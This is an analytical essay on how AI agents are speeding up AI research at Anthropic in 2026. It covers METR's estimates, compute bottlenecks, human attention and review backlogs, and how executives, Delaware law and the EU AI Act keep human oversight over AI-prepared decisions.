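AI research is a good test of these ideas because agents help with much of the work at AI companies while people still direct it. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

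The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

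METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

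METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

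Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same report. METR noted in late November that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting text has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Both more computing power and better methods can reduce that error, so the faster fall doesn't show how much AI contributed. Some acceleration is likely, but the public evidence can't distinguish well between a factor of 1.4 and a factor of 2.

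### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If the whole of AI progress has doubled in speed, the researchers' own work must have sped up by more than that, because their work is only one of its inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate has four steps, each with its own assumptions:

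1. Overall progress is going twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason.
2. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. Training compute has kept growing at its old pace, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
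3. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from the compute they use for experiments. The two are equally important, with an elasticity of one, and experiment compute has not grown faster than before. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes an ever larger speed-up in labour. After several months it might have to be about ten.

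The second step is a weighted average. If better methods used to account for two thirds of progress, and they now improve $m$ times as fast, then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}m + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2, \qquad m = 2.5$$

If they used to account for only half, $m$ would have to be 3. In the third step, methods improve at a pace proportional to $L^{0.5}C^{0.5}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is experiment compute. If $C$ stays on its old path, multiplying the pace by 2.5 requires $2.5^2 = 6.25$ times the labour.

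The fourth step could raise the required speed-up to about ten. For example, suppose the product of labour and experiment compute used to double every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have used up 15 months' worth of discoveries, but their inputs have grown by only six months' worth. AI has to make up the other nine months of growth, a factor of $2^{0.75} \approx 1.7$, so the required speed-up rises from 6.25 to about 10.5. If the product of the inputs used to quadruple every year, the required speed-up would be about 18.

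A tenfold speed-up in this sense is much more than giving every researcher nine assistants. Cotra compares it to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, and so thinks, reads and talks ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches the estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. There is good reason for caution, because the developers in Becker and colleagues' study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

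The estimate is also very sensitive to its starting point, because the third step squares any error. If better methods previously accounted for two thirds of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies only 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 2.8 implies nearly 14 times, both before the fourth step.

In an earlier Redwood Research essay, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt worked in the other direction and calculated that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is roughly consistent with Cotra's method, but his best guess for the speed-up at the time was only 1.55 times. A rise from 1.55 to 10 within months would be extraordinary, so either the newer internal models made an enormous difference or at least one of the estimates is far off. The 1.55 estimate may have been too low, since Greenblatt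 had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Progress on benchmarks and progress in general

METR's figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Cotra's calculation, however, starts from the assumption that overall progress has doubled. If Anthropic improved its models mainly on the kinds of task found in benchmarks, the index would rise faster than the models' general ability, and a smaller speed-up in the researchers' work would be enough to explain the rise.

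For AI progress to keep speeding itself up, better models have to be better at the work that produces the next ones. A model that improves mostly on clean tasks helps researchers with programming but may do little for the messy parts of their job, which then take up a growing share of their time.

### Compute for experiments

Faster researchers want to run more experiments, which takes computing power, but in Cotra's third step they get no more of it than the old trend would have provided. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to raise their compute in proportion. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for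 55% of the gain. Multiplying the 80% that METR attributed to AI by this share leaves AI itself with 44% of the acceleration.

The effect on Cotra's estimate would be even larger. The exponents add to one, so if labour and experiment compute were both 2.5 times as large as on the old trend, methods would improve 2.5 times as fast. The required speed-up in labour before the fourth step would then be 2.5 instead of 6.25. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase in experiment compute, because experiments may use separate compute. But extra chips are expensive and can be hard to get, so Anthropic may have managed only part of the increase that Tadepalli expects.

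If experiment compute can't keep up, the elasticity determines what happens next. People can move their own time from programming to planning, but they can't turn it into computer chips. The production function with the second input held fixed gives a stricter formula than before:

$$G = \big[a\,s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)\big]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $s$ is the speed-up in labour and $G$ is the speed-up in methods. The table uses $a = 0.5$, as Cotra does.

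| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Methods, with 10 times the labour | Methods, with 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour needed for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | not possible |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 | 12 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 6.25 times |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 22 | none | 5 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. If they are improving at that rate, either the elasticity is higher or Anthropic's experiment compute did grow faster than before. At 0.7, the acceleration so far is possible, but most of the easy gains have already been made. Another tenfold speed-up in labour would raise the pace only from 2.4 to 3.7 times the earlier rate, whereas at an elasticity of one, the same speed-up would raise it from 3.2 to 10 times. Overall progress could therefore have doubled whether the ceiling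 is not far above today's pace or there is no ceiling at all.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, would be low enough to end an acceleration driven by software alone. AI research may differ a great deal from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave divergent estimates. METR (2026) summarises a later paper by nine economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which considers whether shortages of data, experiments, or compute for training and running models could end an acceleration.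 Two of its authors write that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Who chooses what to try

Even with unlimited compute, somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out the first stage. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

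Amdahl's law also gives the largest human share that would allow a claimed speed-up. If choosing ideas used to take a fifth of researchers' time and still goes at human speed, their work can speed up at most fivefold. A tenfold speed-up would mean that choosing took less than a tenth of their time to begin with, that AI speeds up choosing too, or that researchers can make up for less careful choices by running more experiments.

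The last two possibilities have some support. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The researcher who used to skip experiments can now test an idea instead of debating whether it is worth two days. Suppose three in ten ideas work when an expert picks them carefully, and one in ten when nobody does. Thirty unselected experiments then yield as many successes as ten selected ones, but use three times the compute. Running more experiments instead of selecting ideas carefully therefore makes compute run short sooner.

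Running many experiments helps only if each one gives a fairly clear answer. In Owen and Bye's test, the agents did not find a method as good as the human one with 3,000 hours of GPU time, partly because they misused noisy scores. Designing experiments may also be harder to automate than choosing a research direction. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed much the same directions as the human authors, but failed to design experiments that could support their conclusions.

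METR found no bottleneck, but how much that reveals about these human steps depends on how much research labour has sped up. Suppose a step took 10% of researchers' time before AI and still goes at the old speed. If their work as a whole now goes 2.5 times as fast, that step takes 25% of their time and might not stand out in interviews. If their work goes ten times as fast, the step takes all of their time, and everybody would notice. So if Cotra's estimate is right, research at Anthropic probably no longer includes any step of that size that still goes at the old human speed. If the speed-up is closer to 2.5, such a step could still be there and start to matter only as agents get faster.

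Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how their researchers divide their time. Records from before and after each new model arrives would show which steps still go at human speed and how much of the day they fill. Timesheets would not capture the hours or weeks that finished work waits for someone to review or approve it.

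## Human attention as the limit on what agents produce

At Anthropic, agents now log many more hours than employees do, but they spend most of each session waiting for a person to reply. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck for what its agents produce.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

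Wilmers and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, combined employment records, logs of agent use, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), explains how they defined most of the measures.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | Running time of sessions that employees started, including any helper agents, compared with 40 hours a week per employee | 6 to 1 by August 2026, and 19 to 1 among researchers |
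| Code | Commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer | 5.1 times the level of December 2025 |
| Waiting | Share of session time in which the agent waits for a person | About 80% |
| Reading | Time to read a week of agents' output at 250 words a minute | About half a working week for non-technical staff |
| Managing agents | Share of a sample of 2,000 chat summaries that a classifier assigned to this kind of work | Up from 10% to 22% |
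| Meetings | Time the median employee spends in meetings | Up 20% in a year |

The six-to-one ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. When those are counted too, agents overtook employees in March, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. An agent hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent can finish in a minute what takes a person an hour, or spend an hour on something useless. The count also excludes only waits of more than 30 minutes, so the six hours may include shorter waits.

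To estimate how much of the extra code was due to agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who hadn't. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code after adopting agents.

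However, the study acknowledges that engineers were not randomly assigned to use agents. Some may have adopted agents when they began a project that needed a lot of new code, in which case the project would explain part of the increase. Non-adopters may also have written less because they were busy reviewing what the adopters' agents produced, which would widen the gap.

Commits are a weak measure of value because an engineer can divide the same work into more commits, and extra code may not be worth having. In an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would otherwise have skipped. Some of it was useful, such as tests and small tools, but people presumably skipped it before because it mattered less. The fivefold rise in commits falls within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 for the speed-up in research labour,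 but it supports that estimate only weakly because writing code is one of the steps that agents speed up most.

A better measure would be the time people would have needed to do the useful part of the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies this measure to records of its own staff's sessions. A language model estimates how long the work would have taken without AI, leaving out work the user abandoned, trivial bugs the agent introduced and then fixed, and explanations of code the agent had just written. METR checked the model against 34 estimates made by staff, though people find these hard to make even for their own work.

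Anthropic also grew unusually fast, tripling in size in a year, so some changes in how people work there, such as longer meetings, may come from growth. It has published only aggregate results, so outsiders can't reproduce the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before the company's expected stock listing. Anthropic sells agents, and it benefits if readers believe those agents work too fast for people to keep up.

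### What 80% waiting means

Suppose a session lasts 100 minutes, of which the agent works for 20 and waits for a person's replies for 80. An infinitely fast model would shorten the session to 80 minutes, while instant replies would shorten it to 20. Even halving the reply time would save 40 minutes, twice as much as the infinitely fast model. This is Amdahl's law applied to one session, where the time spent waiting for replies limits how much a faster model can help.

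But when one person runs many sessions, a waiting agent doesn't necessarily mean lost output. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes at a time and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. The table counts those five minutes as waiting, because the agent can't continue until the reply arrives.

| Sessions open | Share of the person's time in use | Rounds of work per hour | Share of session time spent waiting |
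|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 12 | 80% |

With three sessions, the person is always busy replying to one of them, and twelve five-minute replies fill the hour. Opening seven more sessions adds no output and raises the share of time each agent spends waiting from 33% to 80%. The extra sessions waste little computing power, because a model uses almost none while it waits.

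An infinitely fast model would not increase the output of the person with ten sessions. Their output would rise only if they spent less time on each reply or the agent did more between replies. Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. That doubles the work done per reply if the actions are equally useful, but the longer stretches of work may also take longer to review.

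When several agents are waiting for the same person, a five-minute answer to one also delays each of the others by five minutes. Agents should therefore ask questions less readily than they would if each had its own person to ask.

Sometimes the waiting does reduce output. If someone runs a single session and goes to a meeting for eight minutes after every two minutes of agent work, the agent also waits 80% of the time, and the work takes five times as long as it could. The share of time spent waiting is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much output Anthropic loses. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. With six agent hours for every employee hour, many employees are probably running several agents at once, so much of the waiting is likely harmless.

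### Managing agents becomes a job

Agents produce far more text than their users can read. According to Hochstein's account of the study, one person would need 12 hours to read a week of output in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2% of the output.

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, since much of it consists of commands, drafts and intermediate steps. But 250 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed, and checking a contract or code for mistakes takes longer.

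Employees therefore spend more of their effort on what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, or work on the agents instead of on the task. One employee built an agent to sort the requests that other agents send. Others write specifications for groups of agents, assess agents' performance, or have one agent review another's output. Meta-work made up 22% overall and 29% in the infrastructure department. Bot Mutiny reports the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the classifier counted only conversations with Claude, and employees also work outside those conversations.

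Some meta-work saves time later. If an employee spends an hour writing reusable instructions that save five minutes per session, they recover the hour after 12 sessions. A rising share of meta-work could therefore mean that agents need more supervision, or that employees are working to reduce the supervision agents will need later.

Hochstein, who writes about complex software systems and their failures, interprets these changes through cognitive systems engineering. This field grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, as computers took over much of the control of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. A pilot with an autopilot, for instance, spends less time steering but has to monitor the system and be ready to take over.

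On this view, agents take up attention partly because they coordinate badly with people. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whether the problem is trivial or serious, like children who treat an unopened juice box as seriously as a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper from more than twenty years ago, in which Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that to be a good team member, a machine needs a model of what its human partners believe and intend. An agent that tracked what its user was working on could hold back minor questions until a convenient moment, which would save attention even if the agent became no better at the task.

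The study largely supports Hochstein's reading. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a design team that used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, such as the greetings on Claude.ai. After AI took over the writing this spring, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Meetings increased by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, which suggests people spend more time coordinating and deciding. Employees also take on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives, so a better model doesn't necessarily give them more free time.

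But automation has also reduced the demand for some people's work. Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and only 9% by mid-2026, and about a third of its machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Existing staff got different work, but the company didn't hire some juniors it otherwise might have.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

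Suppose reviewers can check 12 code changes a day and their team writes 10. If changes arrive at random moments and some take much longer to check than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to approval:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of changes that arrive each day, and $\mu$ is the number reviewers can check each day. Approval takes half a day on average at 10 changes a day, one day at 11, and two days at 11.5. Delays therefore grow well before reviewers reach their limit, and a 10% increase in changes can double the wait.

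If agents raise the team's output fivefold, to 50 changes a day, the backlog grows by 38 changes a day. After 20 working days it contains 760, enough to occupy the reviewers for another 63 days. The team could instead merge whatever the reviewers can't get to, which would prevent a backlog but leave 76% of its changes unchecked. Once work arrives faster than people can check it, either the backlog or the unchecked share has to grow, unless the team writes less or finds a faster way to check.

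Evidence from outside the AI companies fits this account. AI Native Landscape cites data from Faros, a company that analyses the work of software teams, in which pull requests rose by 98% but teams delivered no more software, because the bottleneck had moved from coding to review. Some of the rise may be due only to developers submitting smaller changes. The same source cites a Carnegie Mellon University study that found a 40.7% increase in code complexity. More complex code takes longer to understand, so unchecked changes could also slow later reviews.

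Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code at Anthropic that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the code base. People were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code. This is somewhat reassuring, but people undo faulty code only after they notice the fault, and they notice fewer faults if they read less of it. The study also tracked deletions for only 90 days, which is too short to reveal whether a design will be hard to maintain.

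Teams can find more faults with fewer human checks by having an AI review every change first. Suppose five of the 50 daily changes contain a serious fault, and people never miss a fault in a change they check. If they checked 12 changes at random, they would find 1.2 of the five on average. If an AI reviewer flagged 70% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones, and people checked only those, they would check about six changes a day and find 3.5 of the faults. They would still miss the faults that the AI reviewer didn't flag, and the reviewer may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

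Reviews can also speed up. AI Native Landscape reports that Anthropic's legal team cut its review time for marketing material from two or three days to 24 hours. A faster review may mean that AI has removed tedious steps or that people are looking less closely. A team can't tell which from turnaround times alone, so it also needs to know how many mistakes its reviewers miss. It can find out by planting known faults in a sample of the work.

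### The same limit at other companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. According to a detailed summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), two thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, and only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off.

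People can limit output even when the AI works well. One company, for example, introduced an AI tool for approving documents, which managers hoped would double reviewers' productivity and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade staff to take on twice the workload and considered offering gift cards. The slower reviewers may have had no reason to hurry, or they may have been reading more carefully. If they were reading more carefully, pressing everyone to finish in two minutes would have increased the share of work that went unchecked, even though a reviewer would still have approved every document.

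Agents can also use up the attention of people who never asked for their help. Some interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-generated documents that a colleague produces in seconds and others have to decipher. One was a seven-page set of instructions for an IT team. If such a document goes to 30 people and each spends ten minutes on it, they spend five hours in total. The sender may look more productive by any measure of individual output while the company gets less done.

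In other cases, the limit was the work a finished product creates for people. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. A law firm considered building its own recruitment dashboard with AI, but decided against it because somebody would have to maintain the software, and an existing product cost only $30 to $100 a month.

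Companies gained more when they gave people different work. At a construction firm, project managers used to phone each site every morning and compile a progress report for clients. An agent now does this, and the managers spend the time discussing more important matters with clients. Six startups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many staff without AI.

Anthropic interviewed its own Claude customers, so the favourable estimates deserve some doubt. The complaints are more credible, because Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the trouble its product causes. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, but together with the Faros data they show that the shortage of attention isn't limited to Anthropic.

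### Which human jobs are passing to AI

People who work with agents set goals, answer the agents' questions, review the results and take responsibility for them. AI is taking over parts of this work at different rates.

People still set most of the goals. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of the engineers and researchers said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They usually kept high-level planning for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. A chief technology officer in the 58-company interviews called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends heavily on taste.

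The division of work between people and agents is changing, however. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use at Anthropic in the six months before the 2025 study. By September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), though a person may have set the goals of that work before Claude took over.

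Agents can answer many of one another's questions if the answers are in writing. An agent that sorts requests can look up a coding standard or last month's decision, and pass on to people only the questions it can't resolve. People still have to supply unwritten knowledge and make choices nobody has made yet. As AI handles the easy questions, those that reach people will take longer to answer on average, so halving the number of questions may save much less than half the time people spend answering them.

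AI now does more of the reviewing, at least as a first check, and agents at Anthropic already review other agents' work. But someone has to decide whether a criticism calls for a small correction or a new approach, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment made that decision badly. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they preferred to delegate work they could check easily. One described Claude as "absolutely amazing" when work takes little effort to check compared with creating it.

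Responsibility is the hardest part of the work to hand over. One agent can draft a contract and another can check it, but the client will still hold the firm responsible for any mistakes. The person who signs off on the work must either spend time understanding it or accept the risk of approving it without understanding it. Many people seem to avoid this choice by blaming the tool. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 office workers for its *Work AI Index* (2026) and found that 28% blame their own mistakes on AI. The report gives the example of an employee who presents wrong figures at a business review without having opened the spreadsheet they came from. Law or company policy also requires some approvals to come from particular people, however much help they get from colleagues or agents.

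Reviewing well takes experience, and companies may be giving fewer people the chance to get it. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study, told Axios in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the value of a research overview Claude writes in minutes depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. Hochstein points out that if software companies stop hiring junior engineers, they will eventually run out of senior ones. Some Anthropic employees worried in 2025 that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude.

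A law firm in the 58-company interviews faced this problem when AI began writing the first drafts that junior lawyers used to write. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. This takes some of the senior lawyers' scarce time, but it helps the juniors learn what a good draft looks like.

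## How far leaders and decision-makers would set the pace

Suppose AI agents do nearly all the execution in a company. They write the code, contracts and reports, and check most of one another's work. Some decisions still wait for a person in charge. How long they wait depends on why that person has to make them, and better AI removes only some of those reasons.

### Four reasons a decision stays with a leader

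For example, a chief executive might have to decide whether her company should buy one of its suppliers after AI agents have valued the supplier and drafted the contract.

One reason for an executive to decide on an acquisition herself is that she may judge it better than an AI would. Models were still close to the bar or below it on METR's judgment tasks, and the merits of an acquisition are harder to check. This reason disappears once AI judges acquisitions better than she does, but it could take years of completed deals to establish that.

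She may also have private information or relationships. Perhaps the supplier's founder told her over dinner that he would sell only to a buyer who kept his staff. She can tell an AI agent that in one sentence, but her relationship with him is harder to transfer. He believes her promise to keep the staff because he knows her, and because she would find it hard to buy another company if she broke it. A better AI could make the same promise, but that would help only if the founder accepted it.

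The law may reserve a decision for particular people or hold them liable for it. If a deal goes wrong because nobody examined the supplier's debts, shareholders can sue the directors but not an AI model. Only legislators and courts can change this, however capable AI becomes.

Finally, the decision may express what somebody wants. The purchase might raise both expected profits and the risk of bankruptcy, and the family that owns the company has to decide how much risk to accept. An AI that had studied the family's past choices might predict its answer accurately, but if the family chose differently, the prediction would be wrong. For the same reason, cities hold elections even when polls are reliable. The family could let an AI decide, but that choice would also express what it wants.

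The last two reasons could keep people in charge indefinitely without causing much delay. A board can approve a purchase in five minutes if its members don't investigate. Understanding a decision takes longer than approving it, so a leader's effect on the pace depends on how much she insists on understanding.

### Approving 200 decisions a day

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and proposes one. His superior can study them too, and if she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves his proposal, because choosing another project blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could have overruled him.

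Let $B$ be the value to the superior of the best option, $E$ the probability that she knows enough to choose it, and $\alpha$ the share of $B$ she can expect if she approves the proposal unexamined. If the subordinate always has a proposal, a decision is worth on average

$$U = E\,B + (1-E)\,\alpha\,B$$

before counting the cost of her effort. Now suppose that AI agents prepare 200 decisions a day for a chief executive, on matters such as prices, hiring, contracts and repairs. She spends five hours a day on them, and needs 20 minutes to understand one well enough to disagree with it. She can therefore examine 15, which makes $E$ 7.5%. Suppose also that the AI's proposal is the one she would have chosen 90% of the time, and is worth nothing to her otherwise, so that $\alpha$ is 0.9.

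On an average day, 20 of the 200 proposals differ from what she would have chosen. She finds and corrects 1.5 of them and approves the other 18.5. She could stop any of the 200, but she has real authority over only 15.

She isn't being careless when she approves decisions she doesn't understand, because she doesn't have time to control every decision and still keep up with the agents. If she insisted on understanding everything she approved, the company would make 15 decisions a day instead of 200, and their total value would fall from 181.5 times $B$ to 15 times $B$.

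Better AI makes her less likely to examine its proposals. Examining one gains her $(1-\alpha)B$ on average, a tenth of $B$ when the AI matches her choice 90% of the time and a hundredth when it matches 99% of the time. If she has a better use for some of her five hours, she will examine fewer than 15 proposals. Aghion and Tirole derive from their model that a superior investigates less when a subordinate's proposals suit her better. With better AI, fewer bad decisions get through, but she would take longer to notice if the proposals got worse.

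Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a decision matters for a time $T$ and earns nothing while she is still checking it. Let $h$ be the rate at which checking leads her to the best option. If she doesn't discount the future, Aghion and Tirole's condition for approving without any check becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge hT$$

If understanding a decision takes 20 minutes on average, $h$ is three per hour. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the left side is 9, so she should immediately approve anything that matters for less than three hours, such as a price that competitors will answer by the afternoon. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the limit rises to 33 hours. These limits account only for losses from delay, and would be higher if her time were also scarce.

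She can keep more control than these figures suggest by choosing which decisions to examine. If the 15 most important account for half of the total value, she can have real authority over that half. But somebody has to rank the 200, and if an agent does it, she never sees a decision that it ranks too low. If she picks 15 at random instead, she is less protected on any given day but learns how far to trust the rest. After 20 working days she would have examined 300, enough to estimate the 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

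A leader can also set rules, such as a ban on contracts longer than a year without her consent. Rules apply even to decisions she never reviews, and a program can enforce many such rules. Aghion and Tirole describe a related strategy in which a superior builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior deliberately gives up control of less important matters.

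One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for delegation doesn't apply to AI. An employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to work out a good proposal, so a firm can gain by leaving employees alone. They find that the best-run firms overload their managers somewhat, since a manager with too much to do can't interfere. AI agents don't need this encouragement, so a company has less reason to give formal authority to an AI than to an employee. Real authority can still shift to the AI, however, because the chief executive is short of time.

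### What the law requires

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires each member of a company's board of directors to be "a natural person", so an AI can't be one. Its section on officers, who run the company from day to day, contains no such wording. The law also allows others to run the business under the board's direction, so the board need not manage it closely.

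The same law makes it easy for directors to rely on work they haven't checked. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. A report that an employee prepared with AI would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a report directly from an AI agent would, because the text refers to persons. Directors can also act without meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. Delaware therefore gives human directors formal authority but does little to ensure that they have real authority.

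Delaware is also considering whether to loosen its rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was drafting a framework for a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, of AI agents in corporate governance. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the commission that agents could be used to raise money or buy companies. She thought they probably couldn't start a limited liability company, because state rules have "human touches" built in, and she asked whether the state should let them.

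The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, whoever owns them, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people from biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule.

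These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The rule would probably cover the chief executive's hiring decisions but not most of her pricing decisions.

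*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 doesn't deal with a known weakness of oversight. People trust accurate systems more, and the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Article 14 does mention over-reliance, but making overseers aware of it won't give them more time. The chief executive in the example would still have only 90 seconds for each decision, even if she understood automation bias.

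Nuclear weapons have the weakest legal protection of the three. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary contained a similar statement.

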